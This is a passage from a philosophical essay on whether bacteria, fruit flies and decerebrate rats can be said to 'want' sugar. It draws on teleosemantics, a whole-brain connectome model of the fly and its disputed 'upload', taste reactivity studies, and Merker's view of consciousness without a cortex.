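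Macnab and Koshland's experiment raises the same difficulty for sugar. After a sudden rise in attractant, their bacteria kept swimming smoothly even though the concentration was the same everywhere in the water. Their internal signal was false if it represented that conditions were improving in the direction they were swimming, but true if it represented only that there was more attractant than a few seconds earlier.

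Jerry Fodor turned this into a general objection to teleosemantics. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its natural home are mostly flies. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have helped its ancestors equally, so Fodor argued that selection cannot determine which of them the frog's visual signal represents. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) explains the most common reply, which is that selection favours a part *for* the effects that helped, while other effects merely accompany them. This reply distinguishes the heart's pumping from its thumping, but it does not determine what the frog's signal represents. Detecting a dark moving thing helped the frog catch it, and catching it helped feed the frog, so selection favoured the frog's visual system for both.

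The bacterium's receptors have a similar chain of useful effects. In an ancestral cell, galactose changed the state of the receptors, so the cell tumbled less, reached more galactose, got more energy and left more descendants. Adler separated attraction from nourishment in the laboratory, but his experiments do not show which step in this chain determines what the receptors' signal represents. Identifying that step requires a theory of which part of the history matters.

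On Ruth Millikan's account, a signal represents whatever condition had to hold for the system that uses it to do the job for which selection favoured that system. In *E. coli*, that system is the machinery that drives swimming, and its job was to get the cell fed, so the signal represents something like "more food this way". The signal is then false in Adler's mutants, which swim towards galactose but cannot digest it.

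Karen Neander looks instead at what the system that produces the signal was selected to respond to. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity the system never had. *E. coli*'s receptors do not respond to nourishment as such, so their signal would represent galactose, and in Adler's mutants it would be true. The signal would also be about galactose in the water and not just a change in the receptors, because on Neander's theory selection favoured responding to that change as a way of responding to the galactose. If *Rhodobacter* really detects the products of digestion, she would have to treat its signal differently, whereas Millikan could give both species' signals the same content, "more food this way".

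Paul Pietroski invented a case to show that Millikan's approach gives the wrong answer about what a creature wants. Imaginary creatures called kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill each morning to see it. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours their taste for red only because of this. Pietroski would say that the kimu want to see red and may know nothing about snorf. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would hurry towards it. Millikan accepts that on her theory the signal represents "fewer snorf this way". Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But a creature may not act for the best reason available, and Price's answer also makes it hard to explain why the kimu would run towards the flag.

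Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that no existing account solves the indeterminacy problem, and offers a new version of teleosemantics. Dennett and David Papineau are content to leave it unsolved for simple creatures. Papineau thinks that what a state represents can be indeterminate in a creature whose mind is not divided into beliefs and desires. This seems right for *E. coli* if the claim is only about function. We can fully describe what selection favoured by describing the whole chain from receptor to descendants, without singling out one link as the thing the bacterium wants. But the indeterminacy matters if we also want to say that the cell made a mistake.

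### Whether a bacterium represents anything

Teleosemantics mainly aims to explain what a representation is about, but some philosophers deny that organisms this simple have representations at all. Fodor defended the view that human thought works with mental representations, and he worried that the same reasoning would extend to single-celled organisms such as paramecia, and then to thermostats. In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), he argued that a paramecium falls below the threshold for having representations because it responds only to properties that natural laws connect directly to its behaviour, such as the intensity of light. People also respond to properties like being a crumpled shirt. No law of nature covers crumpled shirts as such, so a person has to infer that one is present from shape, colour and so on, and Fodor thought that this inference requires representations.

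Adler's results place *E. coli* on the same side of this distinction as the paramecium. It responds to a limited set of molecules through ordinary chemical binding. If it had swum towards all foods, which are chemically varied, one might have suspected that it was working out which substances were nourishing.

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge draws the line at perception, which he distinguishes from mere sensing, where an organism's states vary usefully with what stimulates it. Perception requires constancy, the ability to pick out the same feature of the surroundings as its effects on the senses change. A person sees a plate as white at noon and at dusk, although far less light from it reaches the eye at dusk. *E. coli* also adjusts to its conditions, but its tags cancel out the effect of a steady concentration and do not let it recognise the same concentration under different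 conditions.

Burge also argues that teleosemantics confuses being accurate with being useful. An animal that flees from a harmless shadow may benefit from being easily frightened, even though it was wrong about the shadow. He thinks biologists can explain everything about a bacterium by saying what it senses, how it responds and how this helps it survive, and that calling its signal true or false adds nothing. He still counts a paramecium's swimming as a primitive form of action by the whole organism. Fodor and Burge therefore deny that such organisms have the representations that wanting, in the guidance sense, would need, but both could accept that a bacterium's receptors have the function of leading it to food.

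Defenders of minimal or basal cognition hold that cognition began in organisms without nervous systems. In *Principles of Minimal Cognition* (2006), Marc van Duijn, Fred Keijzer and Daan Franken argue that *E. coli* has a simple form of cognition because it coordinates sensing with movement. They contrast chemotaxis with how the bacterium switches on its genes for digesting lactose when lactose is available, which changes its chemistry without moving it. On this view, Adler's separation of attraction from digestion supports the case for bacterial cognition, because it shows that the cell controls its behaviour with a system distinct from its metabolism. Pamela Lyon, in *The Cognitive Cell* (2015), adds that bacteria have memory and treat some conditions as better than others.

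These claims mostly concern function and regulation, so they conflict with Fodor and Burge less than the word "cognition" suggests. Burge can accept the four-second memory and call it sensing. A few writers go further, including the psychologist Arthur Reber, who argues in *The First Minds* (2019) that even single cells have feelings, so a bacterium could want sugar in the feeling sense. The chemotaxis experiments don't support this, because the binding of molecules and the lag in the tags explain the swimming whether or not the cell feels anything.

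Even if Burge is wrong and the tags do represent something, this would not amount to guidance, because they would represent the concentration a few seconds ago, not a future outcome such as reaching the sugar. Millikan comes closest to describing a state that represents such an outcome. She argues that simple organisms have representations that report a fact and direct an action at the same time, so one signal in *E. coli* might mean both "more food this way" and "keep going". But that signal affects only how soon the cell tumbles. If an obstacle blocks its way up the gradient, the cell can't choose another means of reaching the sugar, and it gets past only if a later tumble happens to point it the right way.

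## The fruit fly's sugar reflex

When a hungry fruit fly touches sugar with its feet or mouthparts, it sticks out its proboscis, the jointed mouthpart it eats through. Biologists call this the proboscis extension reflex. In 2024, the FlyWire Consortium completed a connectome of one adult fly's brain, a map of all of its neurons (about 139,000) and the 50 million or so synapses, or connections, between them. We therefore have something close to a full wiring diagram for this reflex, and saying that the fly "wants sugar" can seem to add little to such a diagram.

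### From sugar to the proboscis

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2022), in *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, traced the path through the brain by following the wiring forwards from 17 neurons that probably sense sugar at the tip of the proboscis, and backwards from motor neuron 9 (MN9), which lifts the proboscis's largest segment. They found three layers in between: second-order neurons, which receive signals directly from the sugar-sensing neurons; third-order neurons, which receive signals from the second-order neurons; and premotor neurons, which drive MN9. Some second-order neurons also connect directly to the premotor layer.

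To test these neurons, the researchers bred flies in which light switches one chosen type of neuron on or off, a technique called optogenetics. Switching on seven of the nine second-order types they tested made flies extend the proboscis with no sugar present. Silencing six of those seven, one type at a time, made hungry flies respond less often to a weak sugar solution. With a solution twice as strong, silencing made a difference for only two types. Silencing a single third-order or premotor type had no effect even with the weak solution, so the signal seems to have several routes to the muscle.

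A bitter taste can stop the reflex late in its neural path. When the researchers activated sugar-sensing and bitter-sensing neurons together, a premotor neuron called Roundup responded much less than it did to the sugar-sensing neurons alone. A second-order neuron just before it in the path still responded just as strongly. A fly may therefore refuse sweet food laced with something bitter while the early part of its sugar path is still active.

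### A model built from the wiring

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, asked how much of this behaviour the wiring alone could predict. They simulated 127,400 neurons and treated them all as the same simple device, a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Each unit adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added, and fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. Two equations describe it between spikes:

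dv/dt = (g − (v − v(rest))) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the unit's voltage and g is the input it has recently received. When an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse from that neuron onto the unit if the neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. A unit rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45, so v must rise by 7 millivolts for a resting unit to fire. Suppose an excitatory neuron with 100 synapses onto a resting unit fires once. The unit's g jumps by 27.5 millivolts but fades so quickly that v rises by only about 4.3, and the unit doesn't fire. If two such neurons fired together, v would rise by about 8.7 millivolts, which is enough to make the unit fire.

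The wiring came from the connectome, and almost all the other values came from earlier work on flies. The researchers set only one value themselves, the strength of a single synapse, so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9's response to sugar in the model is therefore a weak test by itself. A better test was to shuffle the connection strengths at random among the neurons. The real wiring made MN9 fire in every simulation, but only one of 100 shuffled versions did.

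The researchers then tested the model's predictions in living flies. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one at a time, and checked whether MN9 fired. They then activated the same types with light in real flies and watched for the proboscis to lift. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and ten of them caused it in the flies, as did four of the 95 types for which the model predicted no movement.

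The model predicted that taste neurons with the receptor Ir94e inhibit MN9, though not enough to silence it when the sugar signal is strong. Biologists had not expected this, because these neurons respond to low levels of salt and earlier work suggested that they attract flies to it. In real flies, activating them made the proboscis response to weak sugar less common but did not stop the response to strong sugar. Activating bitter-sensing neurons stopped both responses, as the model had predicted.

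Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could check agreed with the experiments. Okezone's *Ilmuwan Sukses Ciptakan Replika Otak Digital Pertama di Dunia* (2026), an Indonesian news report, gives the figure as 95% and describes it as accuracy in predicting the fly's motor behaviour. That number may come from a test of 106 neuron types, where the model was right about 101. However, most of those types don't move the proboscis, so guessing "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. Without that test, the model's overall accuracy falls to 84%. This is still impressive for a model with so little biology in it, but the predictions mostly concern which neurons respond to a taste and what happens when one type is switched on or off, so they don't measure how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one.

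The model also makes systematic mistakes. Its neurons don't fire until something activates them, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input changes nothing. The model leaves out the slower chemical signals that adjust how neurons respond, including those that signal hunger, so it responds to sugar the same way no matter how long ago the fly last ate.

### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks through a virtual arena, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats when it reaches slices of banana. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg, 2026). The 91% figure appears to come from the 2024 paper, which tested a brain model with no body.

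Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more careful account. The company joined the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulation of a fly's body. When the virtual legs or proboscis touch sugar, the software activates the model's sugar-sensing neurons. It runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, reads the activity of a few chosen neurons, and moves the body for another 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next. The software treats activity in the neuron MN9 as feeding. The neuron oDN1 sets the forward speed, and two others steer.

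Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each event in the virtual world activates the sensory neurons and how much each output neuron affects the body. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands down from a fly's brain, but the engineers used only a handful. The connectome they used doesn't include the nerve cord, which turns such commands into leg movements in a living fly. In the simulation, controllers trained to imitate real flies do this instead. Eon describes the activity in the model's visual system as "somewhat decorative", because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does.

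Critics accept most of this account but reject the word "uploaded". Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that the whole brain model could be replaced by a short script that tells the body to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same, because these movements are already built into the body. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a body like this can hide the brain model's mistakes by turning a badly timed signal into a normal step. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, would judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, not by whether it reaches the food.

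The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment that supports this criticism. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected the wiring of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons, to a simulated fly's body. They then trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, says a random network connected the way Eon's was might also produce a walking fly. How far the comparison holds depends on how Eon joined its parts. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, whereas Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, agrees that the result is not a full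 copy of a fly.

The criticism is strongest for walking. For feeding, the shuffling test showed that the path from sugar to MN9 depends on the fly's actual wiring. The video adds nothing to that evidence, since a script could also have triggered the feeding. A newer connectome includes the nerve cord, and people have since used it to make virtual flies play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source he could find. He reports that most lack a full loop from sensation to movement and concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly yet.

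### What "wants" adds to a known path

When Andregg explains how his company connected the brain to the body, he writes that we know "what the brain does when it wants to move". In Eon's system, "wants to move" means that certain neurons, such as oDN1, are active. An engineer could replace the phrase with the names of those neurons and build the same fly.

If "the fly wants sugar" is about the path to MN9, we could instead say that activity in the sugar-sensing neurons lifts the proboscis unless a bitter taste blocks it. This is nearly as short and predicts more, including that a fly will extend its proboscis into empty air when a light activates those neurons. It also avoids naming sugar as the object, which is a mistake because the circuit responds to water too. In the model, sugar activates 377 neurons and water 391, and 250 of them are the same. Real flies also responded less often to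 plain water when their sugar-sensing neurons were silenced. The signal takes many routes, but this doesn't support the claim that the fly wants something. Bennett's condition requires varied behaviour with no single mechanism in common, and these routes all connect one kind of cue to one movement. The circuit may still have the function of getting sugar into the fly, but that is a claim about what the circuit did in the fly's ancestors.

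For the fly to want sugar in the guidance sense, something in the path would at least have to represent sugar. The sugar-sensing neurons fire when sugar is present, but the philosopher William Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that responding reliably to something is not enough to represent it. Anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain what it does as a representation, beyond being caused by one thing and causing another. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge, and he thinks that a mere detector fails it. The firing pin in a gun moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the cartridge, but nobody thinks that the pin represents the trigger. On Ramsey's view, a neuron that fires at sugar and sets off a movement plays the same kind of role.

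Ramsey accepts that a brain could contain representations that work like a map, which is useful because its layout matches the ground. The fly may have one elsewhere in its brain. Mineault describes a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with activity that moves as the fly turns and so tracks its direction. The sugar path doesn't need a representation like this, because the sugar is already touching the fly when the path becomes active.

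Dretske had already offered an answer to this challenge in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He distinguished what triggers a movement from what explains why the trigger is connected to that movement. In a thermostat, cold triggers the switch, but the builder connected the metal strip to the switch because the strip bends with temperature. What the strip indicates therefore explains why it controls the switch. Dretske thought learning could play the builder's role in an animal. If a state comes to control a movement because of what it indicates, it functions as a representation. Ramsey replies that people also install firing pins because they move when someone pulls the trigger, so the reason a part is there doesn't settle what it does.

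Ramsey seems right that a useful history doesn't make a relay more than a relay. But the innate sugar reflex doesn't force us to choose between Ramsey and Dretske. Dretske denied that his explanation covers innate responses, since an animal that inherits its wiring didn't acquire it because of anything its internal states indicated during its own life. He could say that a fly's sugar-sensing neurons have the function of indicating sugar but deny that this function explains why a particular fly extends its proboscis.

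### Hunger and learning

A living fly's response to sugar depends on how hungry it is and what it has learned, two influences that Eon's fly mostly lacks. In their 2022 study, Shiu and colleagues looked for where hunger acts by using light to activate one type of neuron at a time in fed and food-deprived flies. If hunger changes the path at that neuron or later, the hungry flies should extend the proboscis more often. If hunger acts only earlier, the light bypasses its effect and the two groups should respond alike.

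Activating the sugar-sensing neurons, or either of two second-order types, made hungry flies respond more often than fed ones. Activating any of the other types, or MN9 itself, made no such difference. Hunger therefore seems to amplify the signal early in the path without changing the final steps. The review *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila* describes part of the mechanism. The longer a fly goes without food, the more active a particular dopamine neuron becomes, and dopamine makes the sugar-sensing neurons more responsive. Silencing the dopamine neuron makes starved flies extend the proboscis less often to sugar.

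Hunger makes a given amount of sugar more likely to trigger the same movement. The reflex therefore depends on need, but it doesn't require the fly to represent eating as an outcome, so in the guidance sense it is a gated reflex and not a want. Similarly, a porch light with a motion sensor may also have a daylight sensor, so that movement turns it on only after dark. The daylight sensor makes the response more useful without giving the light a goal.

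Hunger matters for the regulation sense of wanting. A fly becomes more ready to eat when it goes without food and less ready after it eats, so the whole animal corrects a shortage. But the fly is regulating its energy supply, and sugar is one way to restore it. Eon's fly has no such shortage to correct and could keep eating virtual banana indefinitely.

Learning can also change the response to sugar. In *A Dopamine-Modulated Neural Circuit Regulating Aversive Taste Memory in Drosophila*, Masek, Worden and colleagues (2015) touched flies' legs with sugar and their mouthparts with bitter quinine. After this training, the flies extended the proboscis less often when sugar touched their legs. Silencing certain dopamine neurons that connect to the mushroom body, a centre for learning in the fly's brain, disrupted this learned reduction but not untrained flies' response to sugar.

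Dretske's answer to Ramsey is stronger here than it was for the innate reflex. A signal that indicates sugar now stops the fly from extending its proboscis, because sugar came with bitterness in this fly's own experience. Ramsey could still call the result a relay that training has rewired. Even if Dretske is right, the fly has acquired something more like an expectation of bitterness than a desire for sugar. The experiment also doesn't show that the fly would choose another way of getting sugar if the usual one failed.

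It is somewhat more reasonable to say that a hungry fly wants food than that its reflex wants sugar. *Acetic acid activates distinct taste pathways in Drosophila* confirms that starvation also makes flies extend the proboscis more to acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. According to *The Dilemmas of the Gourmet Fly*, a fly that has learned to associate a smell with food doesn't act on that memory while full, because a group of dopamine neurons suppresses the output of the mushroom body. Hunger lifts this suppression. Someone who assumes that a starved fly wants food could therefore predict changes in how it responds to sugar, acid and a remembered smell.

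These changes may share a cause. During hunger, fly neurons release a signalling molecule called neuropeptide F. It quiets the dopamine neurons that hold back the memories, and it probably also starts the process that makes the sugar-sensing neurons more responsive. If it controlled every effect of hunger, we could replace "the fly wants food" with a statement about one molecule and the cells it acts on. That statement would be longer than the one about the thermostat's switch, but it would explain the behaviour in the same way.

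## Rats without a forebrain and the taste of sugar

A rat with sugar on its tongue licks and swallows about as dependably as a hungry fly extends its proboscis. But a rat also has a large forebrain, so watching a healthy animal doesn't tell us how much of this response the brainstem produces by itself. To find out, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren, then at Rockefeller University, studied decerebrate rats in the 1970s. No signals pass between the forebrain and the brainstem in these animals, so the brainstem must produce any response their mouths make to sugar.

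### From the tongue to the forebrain and back

Sugar activates receptor cells in the taste buds, and three cranial nerves carry the signal to the nucleus of the solitary tract, in the lowest part of the brainstem. According to *Taste* (2011), a review of the anatomy and its links with reward, the path then divides in rodents. One branch goes to nearby motor centres, which move the mouth and throat. The other goes to the parabrachial nucleus, higher in the brainstem, and three routes lead from there to the forebrain. One passes through the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, to the taste area of the cortex. The other two go to the amygdala, which helps mark things as good or bad, and to the hypothalamus. In monkeys and people, anatomists have not found the stop at the parabrachial nucleus, and the signal seems to go directly from the nucleus of the solitary tract to the thalamus.

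The cortex, amygdala and hypothalamus also send signals back down to the brainstem, quickly enough to influence all but the first few milliseconds of its response to a taste. In an intact rat, therefore, the forebrain helps control even licking at a drop of sugar.

### Putting the taste in the mouth

Researchers usually judge whether a rat likes a food by measuring how much it eats, but this doesn't work for an animal that never approaches food. Grill (2014), in *Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren*, recalls how the two men solved this problem with the taste reactivity test. They implanted a tube that opened into the front of the rat's mouth, delivered tiny amounts of fluid through it, filmed the rat's face and examined the film frame by frame.

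Healthy rats responded in one of two stereotyped ways. Sugar made them move their tongues rhythmically, as in licking, and swallow. Quinine, which is very bitter, made them expel the fluid from their mouths. In a recent version of the test, Murata and Berridge (2026, *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*) count tongue protrusions and paw licks as positive reactions, and gapes, head shakes and chin rubs as negative ones.

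The test can separate two reasons for eating less of something. In a 1983 experiment that Grill describes, rats tasted sugar, and then some got a dose of lactose, which upsets the lower gut, some got a shock to the feet, and some got an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. All the groups later avoided sugar to a similar degree. But when the experimenters put sugar directly into their mouths, only the rats given lithium chloride reacted as if it were quinine. The others still licked and swallowed. People similarly report that a food that once made them vomit comes to taste unpleasant, whereas one that gives them cramps may still taste good even though they eat less of it.

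### What decerebrate rats do

Decerebrate rats reacted to tastes much as healthy rats did, accepting sugar and rejecting quinine. Grill and Norgren also tested thalamic rats, which had lost everything above and in front of the thalamus. These rats had more working brain than the decerebrates, but they rejected every taste, including sugar. Some structure that still influenced the brainstem in the thalamic rats must therefore have been turning acceptance into rejection. In a healthy rat, something higher up presumably suppresses this structure, but Grill says that nobody has yet identified the neurons responsible.

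Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, compared ten decerebrate rats with ten thalamic and twelve intact ones on simple tests of behaviour. Left alone, the decerebrate rats did nothing except groom, which they did well enough to maintain their fur. They didn't approach food or eat and drink by themselves, so decerebrate rats survive only if someone feeds them through a tube. A pinch of the tail or a squirt of water on the fur could still make them run, jump and climb with good coordination. They could therefore make the movements needed to search for food, but hunger did not trigger those movements.

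Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, found that when decerebrate rats were short of food, they swallowed a taste they had rejected when full, as intact rats do. The brainstem therefore doesn't need the forebrain to adjust its response to a taste according to how much food the body has.

The same rats failed to learn from illness. Several times, Grill and Norgren gave them a new taste and then made them ill with lithium chloride. Intact rats came to reject the taste, but the decerebrates went on accepting it as readily as before. We can't tell from this result whether the brainstem failed to connect the taste with the illness or failed to remember the connection. Other evidence suggests that the forebrain matters even while the illness is setting in. *A Subregion of Insular Cortex Is Required for Rapid Taste-Visceral Integration*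 describes an experiment in which rats received sugar through a tube at intervals for 45 minutes after an injection of lithium chloride. Healthy rats switched from accepting the sugar to rejecting it as the drug took effect. Rats with damage to the insular cortex, which receives signals from the mouth and the gut, generally switched later.

Decerebrate rats responded only partly to other needs. In *Lack of ingestive compensation to osmotic stimuli in chronic decerebrate rats* (1981), researchers dehydrated such rats and gave them water 0.05 millilitres at a time until the rats let it out of their mouths. The rats did not drink more to make up for the lost water. But Flynn and colleagues (1995), in *Dehydration anorexia in decerebrate rats*, found that an injection of concentrated salt water made decerebrates take less sugar solution, as it did in healthy rats. Their brainstems could apparently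 detect some effect of the salt and reduce eating, but not increase drinking.

Decerebrate rats seem to remember tastes briefly. The experiment in *Reward comparison in chronic decerebrate rats* (1997) used two sugar solutions, one ten times as strong as the other. Rats received two seconds of fluid every half minute or so. Intact rats always licked more for the stronger solution. Decerebrates did so only when the two solutions alternated within a session, not when they came on different days. The study concludes that the brainstem can compare a taste with a recent one. Some of the effect might instead come from taste cells that had not fully recovered from the stronger solution.

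All this fits the idea that consummatory acts are mostly reflexes run from the brainstem, while animals mostly learn appetitive behaviour from reward. The decerebrates kept their consummatory behaviour and lost their appetitive behaviour. But "appetitive" and "consummatory" classify behaviour by what it looks like, and "reflex" and "learned" by how the brain produces it, so the two distinctions need not coincide. In the lithium experiments, for example, a healthy rat that gapes at sugar after being ill has learned something about a consummatory act. Both movement patterns are innate, but learning has changed which of them sugar triggers. The decerebrates also don't show that seeking food is learned, because the operation removed much more than the ability to learn from reward. An innate tendency to search would have disappeared too if it depended on the forebrain.

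### How the forebrain adjusts the signal

Work on mice has identified some of the brainstem neurons involved. Jin, Fishman and colleagues (2021), in *Top-Down Control of Sweet and Bitter Taste in the Mammalian Brain*, found separate groups of cells in the nucleus of the solitary tract that respond to sweet and bitter tastes. When the researchers destroyed the sweet cells, mice lost most of their attraction to sweet fluids, even very concentrated ones, but still liked weak salt and avoided bitter and sour tastes. Thirsty mice without the bitter cells drank strong quinine eagerly.

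The researchers also activated the cells with light. Mice licked eagerly at plain water when each lick switched on the sweet cells, and stopped when it switched on the bitter cells. Other mice had learned to taste a fluid and then go to one side if it was sweet and the other if it was not. When the researchers activated the sweet cells while these mice drank water, the mice went to the side they had learned for sweet.

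The sweet cells signal that sugar, or a calorie-free sweetener, is in the mouth, and the mouse's response depends on the rest of its brain. This experiment therefore doesn't show that the cells themselves want sugar. The mice had their forebrains, and decerebrate rats give no sign of being able to choose a side and walk to it.

The forebrain can also change the taste signal itself. When a mouse tasted sweetener mixed with bitter quinine, the sweet cells at the first stop in its brain responded much less than they did to sweetener alone. This effect came largely through the forebrain. Activating the cortical area for bitter taste suppressed the sweet cells and strengthened the response of the bitter ones. In the fly, by contrast, the early part of the sugar path can stay active while a bitter taste blocks the movement at a later stage.

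In recordings from slices of brainstem, signals from the cortex directly excited 28 of 77 bitter cells but almost none of the sweet cells. Signals from the amygdala inhibited all 11 sweet cells tested. The cortex therefore seems to suppress sweet signals through the amygdala. When Jin and colleagues silenced the amygdala with a drug, mice licked a sweet and bitter mixture far more than before, then refused it again once the drug had washed out.

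If rats have the same circuit, a decerebrate rat should accept a mixture of sweet and bitter more readily than a healthy rat does, although it rejects quinine given by itself. The difference might be small, because bitter cells may also inhibit sweet cells within the brainstem, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether the isolated brainstem wants sugar

There is a good case that this circuit wants sugar in the function sense. Sweetness usually marks food rich in energy and bitterness often marks poison, so selection would have favoured a circuit that makes the rat swallow sweet food and eject bitter food. Cutting the circuit off from the forebrain doesn't change that history. But the history leaves open whether the function concerns sweetness, sugar or energy, as it did for the bacterium's receptors.

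The circuit is a poor regulator. A decerebrate rat accepts more food when hungry and less when full, which helps to correct a shortage of food, but only if food reaches its mouth. The rat does not get food for itself, so it would starve unless someone fed it. It does even less to correct a shortage of water.

A decerebrate rat swallows sweet fluid in its mouth, accepts more of it when it has gone without food, and ejects bitter fluid. This description predicts the rat's behaviour better than saying that it wants sugar. If it wanted sugar, we would expect it to drink from a bottle beside it when hungry, and it doesn't.

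To want sugar in the guidance sense, a decerebrate rat would need something in its brainstem that represents getting sugar and uses this to select a means. The rat's failure to learn from lithium chloride is only weak evidence against this, since an animal could have a goal and still be a bad learner. Stronger evidence is that a hungry decerebrate can run and climb but never does either to reach food. Its memory for recent tastes doesn't show that it has a goal, because it could remember the last drop without representing the next one. Licking is the only thing it ever does about sugar, so saying that the brainstem represents swallowed sugar and chooses licking as the means explains nothing that the reflex doesn't.

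### "Liking" and pleasure

The remaining sense is feeling, and the rat's reactions are more suggestive here, partly because human babies react similarly. Jacob Steiner gave newborns drops of different fluids and recorded their faces. The babies relaxed and sucked at sweet fluids, and grimaced and gaped at bitter ones. In a 1973 paper he described the same expressions in infants with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the forebrain fails to develop. *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities* (1983) reports a later experiment in which researchers scored the faces of 23 newborns without knowing which fluid each had received. Some features of the expressions appeared with every fluid, even water, but others consistently accompanied a particular taste and became more common as the solution got stronger.

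Steiner found that infants with hardly any forebrain relaxed their faces at the taste of sugar, as other babies do. This makes it less safe to infer, as a parent would, that a baby who makes this face is enjoying the sugar.

In *Pleasure of the brain*, Berridge argues that these reactions express "liking", a basic process that may ordinarily help to cause conscious pleasure but that introspection can't reach. He prefers facial reactions to food intake as a measure because, according to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, changes in the dopamine system alter how much rats choose to eat but may leave their reactions to a taste in the mouth unchanged.

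If the reactions track "liking", they should change with an animal's condition, as human pleasure in food does. Berridge tested intact rats in five states of hunger and fullness. The rats reacted less positively to tastes when full, and more positively after 48 hours without food, though not after 24. Spector (2015) notes in *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* that a sodium shortage also changes how intact rats react to a strong salt solution in the mouth.

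Small regions of the forebrain, which Berridge calls hedonic hotspots, can also strengthen the reactions. Murata and Berridge looked for one in the olfactory tubercle, an area at the base of the forebrain that receives signals about smell. They injected a tiny amount of one of three drugs into each side and, 25 minutes later, ran a weak sugar solution into the rat's mouth for a minute. In the inner front part of the tubercle, the drugs raised the number of positive reactions to 173%, 183% and 198% of what the same 13 rats showed after an injection without a drug. In 12 other rats, injected further out to the side, none of the drugs increased these reactions. One drug reduced them to 61%, but this result is less certain because the overall comparison of treatments at that site was not statistically significant.

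The rats did not lick before the sugar arrived, and two of the drugs also reduced the few negative reactions, which suggests that the drugs did more than make the rats move their tongues. The drugs could still have worked by making the brainstem more sensitive to sweetness, much as hunger makes the fly's sugar-sensing neurons more responsive. Murata and Berridge have weaker evidence for their proposal that hotspots work together as a network. One drug increased activity in two other hotspots, but neither increase remained significant after they corrected for examining 22 brain regions.

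The word "liking" is useful for intact rats because sweetness, hunger, a past illness and drugs in several separate parts of the brain all change the same set of reactions, and "liking" is a convenient name for what they have in common. Bennett would recognise this reason, since the word covers many cases that no single simple mechanism explains. The word is less useful for a decerebrate rat, because we could list all of the few known influences on its licking. Berridge could still consistently say that such a rat has some "liking", since he counts the parabrachial nucleus as a hotspot and does not require "liking" to be conscious. But this would not show whether the rat enjoys the sugar.

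Decerebrate rats lick at sugar and swallow it, but when it stops coming they do nothing to get more. This is a problem for *Taste*, which describes licks as signs of pleasure and of a desire for more. At least in these animals, licking is not evidence of a desire for more sugar than is already in the mouth.

### Merker's argument about the cortex

The neuroscientist Björn Merker denies that a decerebrate rat must feel nothing just because it has no working connection to its cortex. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), he argues that the upper brainstem brings together what an animal perceives, what it needs and what it should do next, so that it can act in time, and he thinks this is enough for consciousness. According to *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, he gives a central role to the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps an animal turn towards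 things. On his view, the cortex would enrich the experience of creatures that have one, but they could have experience without it.

His best-known evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, in whom fluid fills most of the space where the cerebral hemispheres would be. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes his account of studying them. He read more than 26,000 messages from an internet group of parents and carers, then spent a week with five families, partly at Disney World, and recorded four hours of video. Afterwards he agreed with an earlier medical report that had judged four such children conscious by the criteria of an ordinary neurological examination.

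Most of the objections begin with those criteria. An ordinary examination tests whether a patient is awake and responsive. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, but argues that experience also requires the thalamus and cortex. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) objects that nothing these children do seems to require reflective consciousness. This objection is weaker, because a baby could enjoy sugar without reflecting on it.

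*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* cites strong evidence that human experience depends on the cortex, and says arguments like Merker's overreach. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* agrees that few researchers on human consciousness share his view, but adds that the evidence doesn't definitively exclude it.

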